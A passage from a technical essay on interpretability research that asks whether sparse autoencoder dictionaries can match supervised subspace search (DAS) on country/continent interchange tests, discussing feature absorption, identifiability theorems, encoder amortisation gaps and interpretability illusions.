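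The nearest evidence may be in the appendix of Härle and colleagues, who ran SAEBench on their dictionaries (G-SAEs) and report a "disentanglement" score. If this is SAEBench's RAVEL score, which they don't make explicit, it tests variables outside their labels. The score changed from 0.796 with a standard SAE to 0.788 with a G-SAE trained on toxicity labels, from 0.677 to 0.685 with labels for private information, and from 0.341 to 0.459 with labels for Shakespearean style. The only clear gain was for Shakespearean style, where the standard SAE scored very poorly and the G-SAE also preserved more of the model's next-token performance. That gain therefore looks more like a result of the G-SAE damaging the model less than of transfer from the labelled concept to other variables.

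Mask selection avoids most of this problem because the dictionary is finished before any labels are used. If a few latents then pass the interchange test, the unsupervised training must have produced usable directions. The labels still help somewhat, since a mask over tens of thousands of latents can combine many poor directions into a better one. Repeating the mask selection on a dictionary with random decoder directions, like the frozen SAEs of Makelov and colleagues, would show how much of the score comes from selection alone.

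Labelling far more variables would reduce the need for transfer. Wu and colleagues generated labelled data for all 16,000 concepts in a Gemma Scope list. They then used the methods that had done best on 500 concepts to train collections of directions as large as an SAE. But the list consists of descriptions of SAE latents, so the concepts still had to come from an unsupervised dictionary.

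## Could an unsupervised dictionary match supervised search in principle?

A sparse dictionary could in principle match DAS, but unsupervised training may not produce one that does. When two variables are never separated in the training text, as with a city's country and continent, the usual objectives favour latents that merge them. DAS learns to separate them from labels that describe impossible cities, whose country and continent don't match. Some of DAS's advantage may also come from directions that the model doesn't normally use, and a dictionary could be faithful without matching that part.

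### Can latents span the DAS subspace?

Chaudhary and Geiger take the high DAS scores in GPT-2 small as evidence that the model has separate linear subspaces for country and continent. They conclude that an SAE whose latents span these subspaces could do as well as DAS.

Spanning the subspace isn't quite enough, though. Let the columns of $U$ be the DAS directions and let $S$ be the set of latents that the mask selects. Write $\Delta x$ for the source activation minus the base activation, and $\Delta z_i$ and $\Delta \epsilon$ for the corresponding changes in latent $i$ and in the reconstruction error. DAS adds $UU^{\top}\Delta x$ to the base vector. The latents and the error together make up the whole activation, so

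$$UU^{\top}\Delta x = \sum_{i \in S} \Delta z_i\, UU^{\top} w_i + \sum_{i \notin S} \Delta z_i\, UU^{\top} w_i + UU^{\top}\Delta\epsilon .$$

If the experimenter adds the base's error back, as MIB does, swapping the selected latents adds $\sum_{i \in S} \Delta z_i w_i$. This equals the DAS swap for every pair of inputs under the following conditions:

- The selected latents' directions lie inside the DAS subspace. Otherwise the swap also changes something else.
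- The other latents' directions are perpendicular to the subspace. Otherwise they hold part of the variable at its base value.
- The reconstruction error doesn't vary inside the subspace. Error elsewhere does no harm.

Suppose turning France into Japan means moving from −1 to 1 along one direction. The selected latents supply 1.5 of the required change, an unselected latent for Japanese names supplies 0.3, and the reconstruction error supplies the remaining 0.2. Swapping only the selected latents moves the vector to 0.5. This may still be enough to change the answer, so a dictionary could match the DAS score without reproducing the DAS swap exactly.

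Pairs of opposed latents can always meet these conditions, as in the construction for MIB's 288 dimensions, but about half of those latents are active on every token. A sparse solution has to rely on each city having only one country. Two hundred country latents can span a 200-dimensional space even though only one is active for any given city.

### Output loss cannot choose a basis

Suppose a dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly. The later layers then receive the original vector, so the output loss is zero whatever the latents represent. In the earlier example with one coordinate for country and one for continent, Tokyo is $(1,1)$. One dictionary can write this vector as $1\cdot(1,0) + 1\cdot(0,1)$ and another as $1\cdot(1,1) + 0\cdot(1,-1)$. In general, for any invertible matrix $A$,

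$$x = Wz = (WA)(A^{-1}z),$$

so the directions in $WA$ reconstruct $x$ as well as those in $W$. ReLU latents can't be negative, so the new dictionary may need extra latents for opposite directions. This affects its width and sparsity but not its output loss.

The same argument applies to the later-layer errors in Braun and colleagues' second loss, because they also depend only on the reconstructed vector. It doesn't apply to objectives that act directly on the latents, such as a penalty on the connections between them or a loss on labels.

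Output loss matters when the dictionary can't keep everything, because it favours keeping what the later layers use. For example, it favours the small decisive coordinate $v$ over the large ignored coordinate $u$. An imperfect reconstruction also works a little like an intervention, because it gives the later layers a vector that real text wouldn't produce. But training only rewards making the reconstruction error harmless, and the loss includes no case in which the country should change while the continent stays the same.

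The choice of basis therefore depends on the sparsity term. Factor analysis has no such term, and Shafran and colleagues note that rotating its directions within their subspace leaves the fitted distribution unchanged, so the method identifies the subspace but not the axes inside it.

### One latent per country

Sparsity can choose the wrong basis when one variable determines another. Suppose a model represents a city in country $j$ and continent $k$ as

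$$x = a_j + c_k ,$$

and later layers read the country from $a_j$ and the continent from $c_k$. There are 200 countries and 6 continents. The country parts all have length 3, the continent parts all have length 4, and the two kinds are perpendicular.

A dictionary can have a latent for each country and a latent for each continent. Since every city in Japan is also in Asia, it can instead have a single latent for Japan that writes $a_{\text{Japan}} + c_{\text{Asia}}$. That vector has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$.

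| | Merged latents | Separate latents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of latents | 200 | 206 |
| Squared error and output loss | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents per city | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of activations | 5 | 7 |
| Country swap from Paris to Tokyo | Japan, Asia | Japan, Europe |

The merged latents have a lower loss than the separate ones for any positive lengths $a$ and $c$ and any positive sparsity weight, because $\sqrt{a^2 + c^2}$ is less than $a + c$. With a TopK encoder, merging frees one of the $k$ places for another latent. Adding output loss to the objective doesn't change the comparison, since it is zero for both dictionaries. But only the separate latents pass the interchange test, which requires the continent to stay the same.

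Texts that mention a continent without a country don't solve the problem. If 30% of the relevant tokens are like this ("elephants in Africa"), both dictionaries need continent latents and have 206 latents in total. The separate dictionary now has $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 = 1.7$ active latents on average. The merged one still has 1, because its Africa latent is active only when no country latent is. SAEBench measures this pattern, which is called feature absorption.

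Independent variables don't have this problem to the same degree. If any of 200 countries can occur with any of 20 topics, a dictionary would need 4,000 latents to represent every combination, but only 220 to represent countries and topics separately. A dictionary without room for 4,000 has to keep them separate. Continent adds no new combinations to country, so limiting the dictionary's width doesn't force it to separate those two.

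A Matryoshka SAE could help because a small group of its latents has to reconstruct the activation on its own. If that group has 6 latents, using them for continents leaves a squared error of $3^2 = 9$ per city. Using them for 6 merged countries leaves an average of $0.97 \times 25 \approx 24$ if all countries are equally common. The small group therefore learns the continents. Later latents then only have to add the country part, since the continent latent is already active. This may be one reason Matryoshka SAEs do well on RAVEL, although the calculation assumes a very tidy representation.

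DAS gets the missing information from its labels, which give "Japan" as the country and "Europe" as the continent after the same swap. No ordinary text describes a city that is in both. As with the regression on labels discussed earlier, moving a vector from the country parts to the continent part leaves every real city's activation unchanged, so only an intervention can determine the split.

### What theorems say about recovering variables

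A well-known negative result suggests the problem is very general. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues assume that a set of statistically independent variables $z$ generates the data. They prove that, for infinitely many invertible functions $f$, $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, but every entry of $f(z)$ depends on every entry of $z$. A model built on $f(z)$ can generate the same data, so a method that uses only the data can't identify the original variables.

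For example, if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard normal variables, then so are their scaled sum $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and difference $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so the distribution alone cannot distinguish the two pairs. The theorem shows that the same ambiguity remains even for distributions that change under rotation, because $f$ may be nonlinear.

Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that unsupervised learning can work. Their theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating the data, and real data may have a structure that a method can exploit through its built-in assumptions. But they found this hard in practice. Across more than 12,000 models trained on seven image datasets, the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. They tested a different kind of autoencoder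 with no sparse dictionary, so their experiments provide little direct evidence about SAEs.

Sparse dictionaries do make strong assumptions. The activation has to be a linear sum of a few directions, which excludes most of the functions $f$ in the theorem. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that these assumptions can be enough. Suppose each data vector is $y = Az$, where $z$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries out of $m$, and the dictionary $A$ satisfies the spark condition:

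$$Az = Az' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z' \quad \text{whenever } z \text{ and } z' \text{ have at most } k \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

With enough suitable data, any dictionary of $m$ directions that reproduces every vector with at most $k$ active latents must then equal $A$, apart from the order and scale of its directions. This holds for any training algorithm that reconstructs the data this way, even if there are far more latents than coordinates.

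"Enough suitable data" is a demanding condition because the theorem requires examples of every possible set of $k$ active latents. With 16 latents and 3 active, there are 560 such sets. For a given dictionary, four examples of each set, with random latent strengths, are almost certain to be enough, or 2,240 in total. With 16,384 latents and 32 active, there are about $10^{99}$ sets, far more than any collection of text could contain.

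*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) relaxes several of these requirements. It allows bounded noise, dictionaries with too many latents, and training that minimises the average number of active latents. It also needs fewer sets. For example, one can arrange the latents in a circle and use only groups of $k$ neighbours. But the sets that contain a given latent must have no other latent in common, and the theorem still needs a very large number of examples of each set.

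Countries and continents violate even this weaker requirement. Every set that contains the Japan latent also contains the Asia latent, so the intersection of those sets contains both. Suppose the strengths of the two parts vary from text to text, so that a single merged latent cannot reconstruct them exactly. All the Japanese examples then lie in the plane spanned by $a_{\text{Japan}}$ and $c_{\text{Asia}}$, and almost any direction in that plane can replace $a_{\text{Japan}}$ without making more latents active. The Asia direction is easier to recover because the planes for Japan, China and the other Asian countries meet there. Even an ideal sparse dictionary could therefore recover the continent direction without identifying the direction that represents only the country.

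The other assumptions are also doubtful for language models. Real dictionaries leave errors, and nobody knows the true number of features or whether the same number is active on every token. There is also no known efficient way to check the spark condition in general, because deciding whether a large matrix satisfies it is NP-hard. As noted earlier, pairs of texts can provide other guarantees, but cities violate the assumptions behind those too.

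Song and colleagues argue that TopK SAEs come close to meeting Hillar and Sommer's conditions, because they fix the number of active latents and minimise the reconstruction error. In a synthetic test with 8 coordinates and 16 features, 3 of them active at a time, the average similarity between learned and true directions was 0.97 for a TopK SAE and 0.63 for a standard one. The true features of language-model activations are unknown, so there they compared TopK SAEs trained from different seeds and found an average similarity of about 0.80.

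This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the dictionaries have found the model's variables. The active features in the synthetic data were chosen at random, so no feature implied another. On real text, where one feature can imply another, two dictionaries could both learn one merged latent per country and agree perfectly.

### A good dictionary can have a poor encoder

Even a dictionary with the right directions can assign the wrong activations to them. An SAE's encoder computes all the activations in a single step, but finding the best sparse code for a vector usually takes an iterative algorithm. The resulting loss in accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

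Three directions in a plane, each of length 1 and 120 degrees apart, are enough to show the problem. They add up to zero:

$$w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 0 .$$

If at most two latents are active and their activations are never negative, every vector in the plane has exactly one correct code. The first latent's encoder direction $e_1$ would give the correct value in every case only if $e_1 \cdot w_1 = 1$ and $e_1 \cdot w_2 = e_1 \cdot w_3 = 0$. But the three products must add up to zero, so no encoder direction can work.

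If the encoder uses $e_i = w_i$, for instance, it gives each latent an activation of 0.5 on the vector $w_1 + w_2$, when both should be 1. Doubling the encoder directions corrects this, but then $w_1$ on its own gives the first latent an activation of 2. This affects interchange interventions because the experimenter transplants whatever value the encoder computes. A country latent may have different values in two prompts about the same city only because the other active latents differ.

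O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version. If there are more latents than coordinates, at least two latents can be active at once, and the sparse codes are recoverable in principle, then an encoder of this form can't recover all the codes. Before the nonlinear function is applied, the encoder's outputs have only as many independent dimensions as the activation vector, and applying a function to each latent separately can't restore the rest. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap is zero only for a sufficiently expressive and well-trained encoder.

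O'Neill and colleagues ran synthetic tests where both the codes and the dictionary were unknown. Sparse coding, which solves for each code by repeated optimisation, matched the true codes more than 10% better than SAEs did. On GPT-2 small, replacing the SAE's encoder with a small neural network lowered the reconstruction error from 0.061 to 0.055, with slightly fewer active latents, and raised the median score on an automated interpretability test from about 0.6 to 0.83. They don't know why the network's latents were more interpretable. Sparse coding did no better than the SAE on that test, though they hadn't optimised it for data of this size. They ran no interchange interventions and didn't test TopK encoders.

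A better encoder may therefore close some of the gap with DAS. BeFOND, which also calculates its latents repeatedly, did well on RAVEL, although it differs from standard SAEs in other ways. But better encoding can't fix a merged dictionary. For the cities in the calculation above, the merged code is the sparsest, so a perfect encoder would always find it.

### Finding the right latents

Even if a dictionary contains good country latents, the experimenter still has to find them. The mask gets no gradient for a latent that is inactive on both prompts of a labelled pair. If the pairs cover 150 of 200 countries, the latents for the other 50 never receive a training signal. A penalty on the number of selected latents, like the one Huang and colleagues use, would tend to exclude them. The mask could then score well on new cities in the 150 covered countries but fail on cities in the other 50.

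DAS may generalise better here if countries share a common subspace, because it selects directions that apply to every country at once. But if each country has its own independent direction, DAS has the same difficulty. A fair test would hold out whole countries as well as cities, and report how much a mask improves when the experimenter adds the missing latents by hand.

### Does DAS find what the model uses?

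*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows that a learned subspace can control a model's answer through a pathway that the model doesn't use. This casts doubt on the assumption, made so far, that a good dictionary should reach the DAS score.

Their example is a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units $h_1$ and $h_3$ both equal $x$, $h_2$ is always zero, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The network does not use $h_1$ and computes its output entirely through $h_3$. A base input of 1 gives hidden values $(1, 0, 1)$, and a source input of 3 gives $(3, 0, 3)$. Replacing the base value of $h_3$ with the source value changes the output from 1 to 3, as it should.

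Swapping along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ has the same effect. The two inputs differ along this direction only because of $h_1$, but the swap divides the difference equally between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden values become $(2, 1, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$. The swap therefore turns a difference in $h_1$, which the output ignores, into activation of $h_2$, which is normally zero. This direction would get a perfect score on an interchange test.

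Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and repeating the swap. In the example, this leaves only $h_2$, which is zero for both inputs, so swapping it does nothing. This shows that the original effect was an illusion. If the effect had remained, it would have been evidence against an illusion. They also suggest checking how much activations vary along the remaining direction, since they vary little along a dormant pathway.

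Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues dispute the claim that DAS had used a dormant pathway in one of Makelov and colleagues' cases. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead compare DAS with a swap of the whole activation vector. That swap involves no training, so its effect must come from the model.

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base vectors, and $g$ the gradient of the model's preference for the source's answer. For a small change, swapping along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect

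$$(g \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to $g \cdot \Delta$, the effect of swapping the whole vector. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number.

When $\Delta = (1,0)$ and $g = (1,1)$, swapping the whole vector has an effect of 1, and so does swapping only the first coordinate, which contains the entire difference between the inputs. But the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $g$ has an effect of 1.21, because swapping along it also moves the vector along the second coordinate, where the inputs don't differ. Training with a loss that keeps rewarding larger effects will favor this direction over the accurate one, the first coordinate. If $g = (0,1)$ instead, swapping the whole vector has no effect, but the halfway direction still has an effect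 of 0.5, which is the same kind of illusion as in the three-unit network.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured such excesses in fourteen models. Just before the output, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than swapping the whole vector on almost all tasks. On a sentiment task in one small model, its effect was three times as large. Training the same kind of direction to match the whole vector's effect, instead of to maximise the probability of the source's answer, removed most of the excess. Cross-entropy DAS also had a larger effect than the whole vector at most places inside the networks, including some where swapping the whole vector had no significant effect.

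These figures don't translate directly into an error in the RAVEL scores. RAVEL and MIB count correct answers, so making an already correct answer more probable doesn't raise the score. Their tests also require some answers to stay the same, so DAS should score higher than the whole vector if it isolates the country properly. But the results show that cross-entropy can favour directions along which real inputs hardly differ, and such directions might also help to produce a city that is in both Japan and Europe.

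More flexible versions of DAS make the problem worse. Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that if the alignment between activations and variables can be any nonlinear function, almost any algorithm can fit almost any network. An activation vector often contains enough information to identify the whole input, so an unrestricted function could recover the input, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and choose an activation vector that produces that output. Passing the test this way would not show that the network follows the algorithm.

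Linear DAS can't do this in general, because it can only rotate the space and swap coordinates. But Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that Sutter and colleagues sometimes saw even linear alignments score higher than the network's own accuracy, and suspected that the alignment had partly learned the task. This objection applies more strongly to the nonlinear extensions of DAS that scored higher on MIB, although they are still much more restricted than an arbitrary function.

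The comparison may therefore be unfair to a dictionary trained on squared error. Pointing latents along directions in which activations never vary doesn't reduce that error, so training does little to make the dictionary learn the dormant part of a DAS solution. End-to-end training doesn't discourage such directions in the same way, as the example that moved $v$ into the unused coordinate $w$ showed. An end-to-end dictionary could therefore narrow the gap with DAS by learning the same kind of illusion.

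Makelov and colleagues' checks could separate these cases if researchers ran them on both the DAS subspace and the selected latents. For country and continent, researchers would also have to confirm that the remaining directions still change one answer without changing the other. Nobody appears to have published these checks for both DAS and a sparse dictionary on the same RAVEL or MIB task, so it is unclear how much of the measured gap a faithful dictionary should close.
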